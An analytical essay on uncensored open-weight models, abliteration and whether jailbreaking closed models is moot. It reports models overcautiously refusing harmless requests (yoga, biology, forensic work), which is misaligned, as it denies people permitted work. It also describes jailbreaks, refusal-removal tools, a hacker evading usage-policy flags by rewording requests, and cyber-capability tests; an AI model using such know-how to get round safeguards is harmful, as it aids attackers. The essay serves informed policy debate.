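# What open-weight and uncensored-model developers think of jailbreaking closed AI models

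## Open weights, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. People can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service, which the developer can monitor, block and update. Both kinds usually refuse some requests, such as for help making a bomb.

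A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without changing its weights. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour rather than one narrow task. Some developers who share open-weight models instead change the weights to remove refusals, which they often describe as censorship. Some of them think jailbreaking a closed model matters little when comparable unrestricted models are free to download. Whether they are right depends partly on what a jailbroken closed model lets a user do beyond the best unrestricted tool already available.

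### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a base model, which can continue a piece of text but hasn't learned to answer questions or refuse them. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on example conversations. Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models, wrote in *Uncensored Models* (May 2023) that if some of the answers in these examples are refusals, the model learns from them when to refuse and how to word the refusal.

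Many open models of that period learned to refuse requests because their developers trained them on answers collected from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse. In the dataset for a model named WizardLM, Hartford found a playful request to hide a short message in a list of quotations, as a spy might. The recorded answer was a refusal on the grounds that espionage is illegal or unethical.

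Larger companies put much more work into refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from people's judgements which answers they prefer, and its scores are then used to train the chat model. Direct preference optimization adjusts the chat model's weights directly from the preference data, without the second model.

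Either way, the result is a tendency, not a rule a programmer could look up, and it errs in both directions. Some harmful requests get through, while users complain that innocuous ones are refused, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR's Huo Jingnan. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore scores models on both kinds of error, and the company separates refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's service.

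### Safeguards on a server and on a laptop

Only whoever runs a model can add blocks at the service level. A company with a closed model can add safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. It can also log what users ask, ban accounts and fix weaknesses after release.

An early example of such repairs involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI released at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. By 2:29 that afternoon, someone using the name Pliny the Prompter had posted a jailbreak, which OpenAI later patched, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Pliny also used OpenAI's tool for building custom chatbots to put a jailbroken version on the ChatGPT website. OpenAI took it down after a few hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released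 by hacker*.

Most of these safeguards no longer apply once a model is on a user's laptop. The user doesn't have to run a classifier, no company sees the requests, and there is no account to ban. Releasing a safer version later doesn't change the copy the user already has. Refusal training remains because it is in the weights, but the user can change those too. Sokhansanj points out that there is then no single provider through which to enforce a content policy or monitor use.

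Mistral and DeepSeek release open weights but also run public chat services, where they can filter and monitor chats as OpenAI does. A user's options after a refusal therefore depend on where the model is running, not just on which company made it.

### Two ways round a refusal

When a hosted model refuses a request, the user can only try another prompt. Jailbreakers have used role-play, other languages, ciphers and poetry. This takes some skill, and the provider may block these methods at any time.

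Someone with a copy of the weights can alter the model. Developers call their own open-weight models "uncensored" when they have trained or altered them to rarely refuse. Hartford deleted refusals and answers he considered biased from the example conversations, then repeated the fine-tuning on what was left. A later technique, abliteration, alters the weights to suppress the internal signal that refusals depend on, without retraining on new conversations. Other developers merge an uncensored model with a second model to combine their abilities.

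Uncensored models may still refuse a fifth or more of unsafe requests, and unmodified models comply with a fair number. Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. In a separate test, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that uncensored models answered 69% of harmful prompts without a refusal, compared with 23% for ordinary models.

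Ownership matters to the dispute because jailbreaking a hosted model and altering a downloaded one override different people's decisions. Someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT overrides a company's choices about its own service, on machines the company controls, and the company takes the blame for the output. Someone who alters a downloaded model overrides a choice that the developer gave up control over by releasing the weights. Hartford accepts the distinction. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, but he objects to the same behaviour in a model on his own computer. Taken strictly, his position does not clearly justify jailbreaking a company's hosted model, though it does not condemn it either.

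Downloading a model also doesn't quite make it the user's property, because developers release weights under licences, some of them restrictive. Lin and colleagues traced the uncensored open models behind a set of web applications and found that at least a quarter of the models were being used in violation of their licences.

### The people and the platform

Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, released the WizardLM-Uncensored models in 2023 and then Dolphin, a family of models that began as an open imitation of Microsoft's Orca. That year the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* covered it critically. Hartford told the outlet that the firm had paid for Dolphin's computing and had no control over the project, only a say in whether he thanked it publicly. The firm took no equity and did not disclose the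 sum. Because it gave similar grants to several open-source developers, the grant is stronger evidence that a leading investor was comfortable with uncensored models than that the firm shared Hartford's reasons for making them.

Business interest has since become more direct. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned a version of Dolphin from Hartford. A start-up in Palo Alto has named itself Abliteration. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that it advertises AI that "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026, it launched a model built on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

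Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration and whose website advertises "fully automatic censorship removal". Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study from the firm 10a Labs, counted about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. Heretic accounted for 54% of the new models in early 2026, so other methods, or unlabelled uses of Heretic, must explain part of the rise.

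Pliny the Liberator, from the GPT-4o episode, is the most prominent public jailbreaker, meaning someone who finds jailbreaks of closed models and announces or publishes them. Pliny also works on open models. PT Security's *A tool for bypassing LLM censorship has been released publicly* (2026) reports that Pliny's account, elder_plinius, announced OBLITERATUS, a tool for removing refusals from open-weight models, on 13 February 2026. *The Persuasion Architecture of OBLITERATUS*, on austegard.com, examines the rhetoric of the tool's slogan, "Break the chains. Free the mind. Keep the brain."

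OBLITERATUS found users among open-weight developers. Nous Research's documentation page *mlops obliteratus* offers it as an optional skill for the company's Hermes agent. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a comparison of altered versions of a small Google model, reports that the OBLITERATUS version had 36 times as many downloads as the next most downloaded, although it had lost more of its abilities than any other version tested. The tester attributes its popularity to Pliny's reach and to the story that an AI agent had built it unaided. Jailbreakers and uncensored-model developers therefore share some tools and audiences, but this does not show that Hartford or Weidmann approves of jailbreaking closed models.

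Most of the sharing takes place on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets. Its content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October 2026 the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Similar models stayed up, and the company did not explain why it treated them differently to Stokel-Walker (2026), whose article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* appeared in the AI newsletter Transformer.

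### How many uncensored models there are

Journalists and researchers have counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face in several ways.

| Source | Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stokel-Walker | more than 6,500 | July 2026 | models with the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" |
| WYSU | over 6,000 | May 2026 | abliterated models; about 600 in 2024 |
| Garcia and colleagues | 12,360 | January 2024 to early March 2026 | originals, compressed copies, merged models and some datasets |
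| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | published October 2025 | repositories that match keywords for removed safeguards |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | to March 2025 | any model without proper safeguards |

The totals differ mainly because the studies use different definitions. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model with nearly 20 million downloads. Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay", which would match some models whose makers had little interest in refusals.

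Copies inflate the figures further. Volunteers compress popular models to run on ordinary computers, and upload each version separately. Of the 12,360 repositories that Garcia and colleagues found, 8,164 were compressed copies, 3,471 were originals, 547 were merged models and 178 were datasets. The researchers relied on a single pass by an AI classifier and did not check its accuracy against human judgement, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. Still, roughly 3,500 is the most useful estimate of how many distinct uncensored models people had published by early March 2026. At the rate people were publishing them then, the number is probably much higher now.

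Use is harder to measure than supply because developers have no record of how their models are used on private computers. Garcia and colleagues looked at public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 that rely on or recommend an uncensored model. Dolphin powered 30% of them, largely because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers it by default. The researchers classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The largest category was general-purpose chatbots.

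### Who speaks for these developers

Garcia and colleagues counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published an uncensored model by early March 2026, and 61% of them had published exactly one. Very few of these developers have explained themselves in public, and no survey of them appears to exist. The evidence of their opinions comes from essays, interviews and posts by a few people, mainly Hartford and Weidmann. Those two have shaped the field more than most, but people who write manifestos or talk to reporters may well hold stronger views than someone who uploads a single altered model.

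Casual posts also disagree. In a short exchange on the forum Hacker News, the user hleszek called removing refusals a "solved" problem for open-weight models and thought that refusals now served only to avoid lawsuits. Another user, jakkos, replied that every abliterated model they had tried was damaged and still often refused. A third, akersten, said that developers now train models to resist abliteration.

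## The argument that refusal training is censorship

Hartford wrote *Uncensored Models* because people kept asking how he had made his models, and most of the essay is instructions. He gives his reasons for making them in four numbered points. He never uses the word "censorship", and calls the values and refusals that a chat model acquires in training "alignment". He objects to who chose them. He observed that models trained on ChatGPT's answers tended to follow American popular culture and law, with "a liberal and progressive political bias". Outsiders could not see why OpenAI had chosen those values.

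In the ordinary sense, a censor stops people from speaking or reading. When a company trains a model to decline some questions, people can still look elsewhere, and if the company releases the weights, they can also alter the model. The term "censorship" fits better if a few companies' models become the main way people find information, because free speech protects readers as well as speakers.

Hartford thought his human critics were prone to "shrill demagoguery", so he asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to rebut his argument. *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models* presents its five objections, followed by five replies he also asked it to write. Hartford found some validity on both sides but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct", and did not answer the objections himself. GPT-4 argued whichever side he asked it to, so the exchange isn't evidence of who is right,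 though some of the objections are good.

### Whose values

The first of Hartford's four points is that no single culture's values should apply to every model. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model", he wrote, naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. He thought OpenAI's values were "pretty good" for general purposes, but he rejected the idea that there is one correct set of values, or that OpenAI's should be it.

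This argument is persuasive about politics, religion and sex, where people disagree about what a good answer is. It is much weaker for Hartford's own examples of dangerous requests, instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine. The groups he names do not disagree about whether a chatbot should teach bomb-making, so a model for any of them could keep nearly all its safety refusals and change only the contested answers.

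GPT-4's rebuttal raises the case of a hate group that wants a model too, and Hartford's wording doesn't exclude any interest group. WYSU describes a possible example, supplied by the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, in which someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. GPT-4's reply on Hartford's behalf was that the police should deal with extremists and that restricting the tool might suppress free speech.

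Hartford's attempt to remove bias by filtering his training data also has a problem. A commenter on the essay thought refusals were fairly easy to spot, but asked how anyone could identify biased answers without adding a bias of their own. The essay gives no standard for identifying them. Deleting answers correctly identified as biased still wouldn't make the model neutral, because the remaining conversations and the base model's training text have slants too.

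Open Assistant, a chatbot that 13,500 volunteers helped build, shows how a loosely moderated model can give slanted answers. When The New York Times asked it about the apparent dangers of Covid-19 vaccines, it answered that drug companies don't care if people die and "just want money", as Thompson reported in *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (2023). Its answers later moved closer to the medical consensus. Open Assistant was not one of Hartford's models, but it isn't clear that his method would have prevented that answer.

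### Lawful uses

Hartford's second argument, that refusals block lawful work, has the most evidence. He gives the example of a novelist whose characters rape, torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*. He defends erotic role-play as a legal use whether or not other people approve of it. He also defends curiosity, arguing that wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one and that the knowledge is not illegal.

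Even people who wanted safeguards ran into this problem. Open Assistant's developers built a safety system and found in early tests that it blocked legitimate questions, according to Andreas Köpf, who led the team. In a more serious case in 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to use hosted models to investigate an attack by AI agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the forensic work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", a position close to the one Hartford took three years earlier.

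These cases show that developers often draw the boundary in the wrong place, which is a reason to move it, but they do not show that a model should have no boundary. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi favours studying ways to customise models without removing every safeguard, according to a Taiwanese report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Hartford could reply that whoever customises a model still decides what other people may ask. That objection is fair if a company does the customising, but much weaker if users can adjust their own copies.

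Curiosity is the hardest of his examples because a model can't reliably tell a curious reader from someone who plans to act on the answer, and a model that never refuses will answer both.

### The toaster and the knife

Hartford writes in his third point, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He says his toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he sees no reason for a model on his own machine to argue with him.

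GPT-4's rebuttal was that the analogy is flawed because AI, unlike a toaster, can have "far-reaching societal impacts". That is vague. A more precise objection is that a toaster mostly affects its owner and a knife can injure someone else, but a model can also explain how to poison someone, answer follow-up questions and correct mistakes in the plan. Owning a thing does not include a right to use it against other people, so owning a model gives someone the right to run it but does not determine what help it should give them.

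Hartford accepts part of this, telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. But holding someone responsible afterwards does little for the victim, and nobody else sees what a user asks a model on a private computer to do. The Times found that WizardLM-Uncensored would not explain how to build a bomb but did offer several methods of harming people, while ChatGPT refused similar prompts.

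Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, preferred to compare AI to a search engine. That comparison is better because both supply information, but a chatbot can also encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm. He worried about the effect on someone with no other social connections.

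GPT-4's replies to Hartford include another comparison with cars: people can misuse them, but society sets rules for drivers instead of banning driving. The comparison supports his argument less than it first appears to, because drivers need licences and manufacturers must meet safety standards, whereas anyone can download an uncensored model anonymously.

Even if the ownership argument succeeds, it covers only private use, and Hartford also published his models for everyone. Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant, made a related point when he told the Times that fake news does harm when it is distributed, and that nobody would care if he kept 10,000 false articles on his hard drive. That holds for propaganda, which needs an audience, but a person can follow instructions for a weapon without one. The distinction between keeping and distributing also counts against publishing a model,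 because doing so gives it to strangers whose purposes the developer cannot know.

Publication is also hard to undo. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, which could make a release "catastrophically irreversible". According to the article, a model's capability limits how much it could help a terrorist, while its safeguards and disposition determine how much it does. Removing refusals therefore becomes more dangerous as models improve. Hartford was writing about the small models of 2023, and his argument may not extend to their more capable successors.

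Hartford also told the Times that uncensored models were as inevitable as the printing press or the car, and that opponents might at most have delayed them by a decade or two. If he is right, any one developer's release matters less, but it could still do harm, and a delay of a decade or two would give people valuable time to prepare.

### Values added afterwards

The last of the four points is technical. Hartford wants "composable alignment", in which people start with a model that follows instructions but has no imposed values, then add the values they choose. He argues that without such a model, they have nothing to build on.

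Hartford overstates the need to start with an unaligned model, though it would be convenient. Heretic works on models that already refuse, so a developer's choices need not be permanent, and someone who dislikes a model's values can alter them directly. Nothing in Hartford's plan ensures that anyone will go on to add values to the unaligned model, and some of Open Assistant's volunteers didn't want any added. One wrote in the project's chat room that the model should repeat a racial slur a thousand times if told to, a deliberately offensive example meant to show that it should have no "arbitrary limitations".

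### From a user's own copy to a company's service

Hartford concedes that public chatbots should resist answering dangerous questions. He says that spreading bomb and drug recipes is "not a worthy goal" and that refusals protect the company running the service from political, legal and public-relations trouble.

Hartford's ownership argument favours the company when the model runs on the company's servers, and his other arguments don't justify jailbreaking it either. If every group deserves its own model, developers should build more models. A novelist whom ChatGPT refuses can use an uncensored model, and Hartford built his for such uses. Composable alignment requires weights that a developer can train, which a jailbreak doesn't provide.

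Defending jailbreaks of closed models requires a further premise. One possible premise is that companies owe users access, perhaps because a few companies control something everyone needs. Paying for a subscription is a weaker basis, since the customer also accepted the company's terms. Another possible premise is that outside testing is a public good. This fits well with Hartford's concession that public chatbots ought to resist dangerous questions, since testing shows whether they do. But it justifies finding and reporting a weakness more readily than using one to get a forbidden answer, and it does not settle whether the tester should publish the method. Hartford's essay contains neither premise.

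### Weidmann on power

Weidmann, who created Heretic, a tool for removing restrictions from models, told NPR in May 2026 that "this very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He warned that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, it would "lock in power structures forever". He was working to keep Heretic available in case platforms such as Hugging Face removed abliterated models. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026) reported that Weidmann, a 41-year-old German programmer, had been found dead in the Indian city of Bhopal.

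Weidmann's argument concerns the balance of power between people, so unlike Hartford's it doesn't depend on whose computer runs the model. If the strongest models are closed and their owners can use them without restriction, a free copy of a weaker model reduces the owners' advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who accepts this reasoning therefore has some reason to welcome jailbreaks of closed models too, though in the NPR interview Weidmann applied it only to the availability of unrestricted models.

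One weakness of this argument is that unrestricted models don't go only to people without power, and some who get them will use them against people with even less power. WYSU cites a cybercriminal forum where one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. Weidmann saw criminal use as a consequence of AI models being tools.

In November 2026 he described an abliterated model as essentially an answering machine that answers whatever the user asks. According to 何, he maintained that most demand came from legitimate research. The available counts of public software projects cannot confirm or refute this, because researchers could not tell what most of the projects were for. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, agreed that such models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities but saw clear risks in giving them away. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics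 and games technology, thought the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

### What Hugging Face removed

The platform that hosts most of these models has not adopted either side's position. In October it removed the version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, but other models from the same developer, Audnai, that were described as unrestricted or abliterated stayed up. One was another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader's version also stayed up, and its description said it had successfully produced ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes in tests.

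The removed model's advertised purpose seems the most likely reason it was treated differently, although Hugging Face has not confirmed this. A rule based on advertised purpose would fit the knife analogy, since a shop can sell kitchen knives but refuse to stock one labelled for stabbing. But it would do little to limit what people can download, because an uploader can change the description without changing the weights. Such a rule also does not seem to explain why the model with the ransomware description was not removed.

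Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, wrote that AI systems can both contain content, as a video does, and serve as open-ended tools. They considered this combination one of the hardest problems platforms had yet faced. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks a rule, but nobody can read everything a model might write.

Stokel-Walker thinks that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the question more pressing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had defended open weights in a public letter in July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open models in the United States. Wright (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the letter, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Huang argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced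 AI without training it themselves, and that open models are easier to make safe because more people can examine them. These arguments support sharing weights, but not removing the safeguards afterwards.

### Selling a model that doesn't refuse

The start-up Abliteration uses Hartford's second argument as a sales pitch. Wright, who reported the launch of its GLM-5.3-based model for Gizmodo, thinks the company is trying to attract developers annoyed by excessive refusals. Many of Anthropic's customers had complained in June 2026 that the new Fable 5 model declined harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity.

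Abliteration argues in its defence that security work requires a model that will carry out attacks. Its page *Build the cyber tooling other models refuse* suggests using one to reproduce known vulnerabilities to check that a patch works, write rules to detect new threats and analyse malware. Hugging Face's experience shows that the need is real. But attackers can use the same skills, and Abliteration doesn't explain in its pitch how it would tell attackers from defenders.

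The ownership argument doesn't help Abliteration, because customers send their requests to its service. Another of its pages, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, offers subscriptions from $10 a month and promises not to record what customers ask or receive. A service for developers is closer to the popular public chatbot Hartford had in mind when he made his concession than to a model on someone's own computer. Hartford's work for Venice.ai, which sells access to models, raises the same difficulty.

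A spokesperson for Abliteration told Wright that the company's models would not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Few people would object to the first restriction, but both reflect values that the company chose for its customers. Abliteration therefore disagrees with OpenAI and Anthropic about how many requests to refuse, and has given up the stronger claim that a supplier should not refuse any.

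In October, Abliteration launched a cheaper model, based on one from DeepSeek, for "product owners and defenders". That week, developers were rushing to fix two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about seven in ten websites. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, observed that the model might also interest people other than defenders.

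Others had objected to the earlier launch. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called it a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in models that are effectively already jailbroken. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found it "alarming" that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without regulation. No federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's new voluntary scheme for pre-release checks exempted open-source models.

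## Whether circulating weights make jailbreaks moot

Someone who already has an unrestricted model at home may see little reason to care whether other people can jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude. Neither Hartford nor Weidmann appears to have set this argument out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after the developer has released them.
2. People who have the weights can remove the refusals.
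3. Open-weight models are nearly as capable as closed ones.
4. So a jailbreak of a closed model gives a malicious user little that a free download would not.

Whether circulating weights make a jailbreak moot depends on how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond the best unrestricted tool already available. If it adds almost nothing, it may embarrass the company but does not put anyone in much more danger.

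Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, made a similar argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* about Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders in April 2026. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to spend less effort mandating strong safeguards and more securing computer systems.

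Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker said he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker got his answer by rewording the request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. That is plausible for routine break-ins, but we can infer little from it about attacks that only the newest models can carry out.

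### Weights that nobody can recall

The first premise is true. A developer who releases weights gives up the safeguards of a hosted service for good, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Z.ai's one chance to be careful with GLM-5.3, the model behind several of the altered versions described earlier, was before it released the weights. In August 2026 it held them back for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

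Because copies of open weights are permanent, attackers will always have access to a minimum level of capability. That minimum rises with each new open model, but it could still be far below the capability of the best closed model.

### What removing refusals does

Abliteration grew out of a discovery about how chat models refuse. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with the text. Just as two numbers can give a position on a map, thousands can give a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving in a direction in that space changes many of the numbers at once, in fixed proportions, as moving north-east on a map changes both coordinates. Some directions correspond to recognisable features of the text, such as its sentiment or language.

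Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depended largely on one direction in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. When they suppressed that direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Because both changes affected refusals, the direction very probably helps to cause them.

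The researchers could make the change permanent by editing the weights, for less than $5 in computing on a 70-billion-parameter model. The developer FailSpy then built a software library based on the finding, according to *What does abliteration actually cost*.

Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak that adds a string of apparent nonsense to a request. In Qwen 1.8B, the string suppressed the same direction. They tested only one string on one small model, but the result is weak evidence that jailbreaking a model and altering its weights can have similar effects inside it.

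The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. These tests use short answers, so they could miss damage that appears only in long tasks. Users' complaints about broken abliterated models suggest that other people's edits are often less careful.

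*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of unclear questions, and found that each had its own direction. The directions shared a common core, but suppressing one left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) reviews other work which found that many different directions could control refusal, and that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. An altered model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

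These findings may explain why altered models still refuse some requests, but such refusals offer little protection. A user who needs only one answer can ask again, as AISI's testers did when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task.

A more promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Early research described by NPR found that filtering material on biological weapons out of the training data can reduce how often a model gives harmful information. Suppressing refusals can't reveal facts the model never learned. The approach looks much harder to apply to hacking, because the skills needed to find and exploit a flaw overlap heavily with ordinary programming and security work.

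For cyberattacks, then, the second premise is close to true, and attackers may not even have to alter the weights. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, far more than $5 but trivial for a criminal group.

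Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that their method for removing refusals did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already do the same by retraining. They also warned that the risk could become significant as models improved. Models are now much more capable, so that warning is more relevant today than their reassurance.

### How far open models are behind

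Most of the measurements concern hacking. In July 2026 AISI reported results on 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest suited someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

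AISI also ran models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer such networks to test on.

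The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does similar work for the US government, reached much the same result. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from six months earlier.

A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in what models can do, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat them. That July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The best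 closed models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Within weeks GLM-5.3 had closed much of that gap. In Anthropic's tests, published in September, it built a complete exploit for flaws in the same Chrome component in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, according to Vonk. Chance could easily produce that difference. On a second set of 100 tasks the two models scored 4% and 6%, while GLM-5.2 scored zero. One researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A lighter version of the model built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026).

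Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, so it benefits when open models look dangerous. But CAISI had already published its own assessment on 17 September, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to Le Fil IA, that assessment supports Anthropic's conclusions.

GLM-5.3 had caught up with a model announced about five months earlier on one kind of task, but it did less well on complete attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

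An advocate of open models wrote in *When guardrails go wrong* that open models "have almost caught up" with closed ones. That is reasonable if it refers to the time lag, but it poorly describes the difference in what the best open and closed models could do by 1 December 2026. AISI reported that day, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. AISI had switched the safeguards off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. Even so, a jailbreak that unlocked all that ability would add a great deal to what an attacker could get from open models like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open models will match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI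 released in mid-November, between March and June 2027.

### What a jailbreak adds in practice

Comparisons like these probably overstate what a jailbreaker gains. The testers turn off a closed model's safeguards, but a jailbreaker has to get past them, and Arditi and colleagues note that jailbreak prompts can make a model's answers considerably worse. The provider can also detect an attack halfway through. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that careful prompting might get one forbidden answer from Anthropic's Fable 5, but that avoiding detection throughout a 32-step network takeover is much harder. The gap between open and closed models is largest in these long attacks, so a jailbreak that works for a single question may add almost nothing to what an open model already offers.

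The same article argues that how much a more capable model helps depends on the attacker. Mythos would help an amateur far more than GLM-5.2 would, because the amateur cannot supply the skill that GLM-5.2 lacks. A hostile government with hundreds of experts would gain less from using Mythos instead.

Hardware is another reason a free download may not replace a jailbroken service. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3's base model 700 billion parameters (weights), while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. Even 320 billion weights would need about 160 gigabytes of memory at half a byte each, more than almost any laptop has. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and often defends open models, argued in April 2026 that weights are not enough without the computing power and software to use them,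 according to a summary of his post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*.

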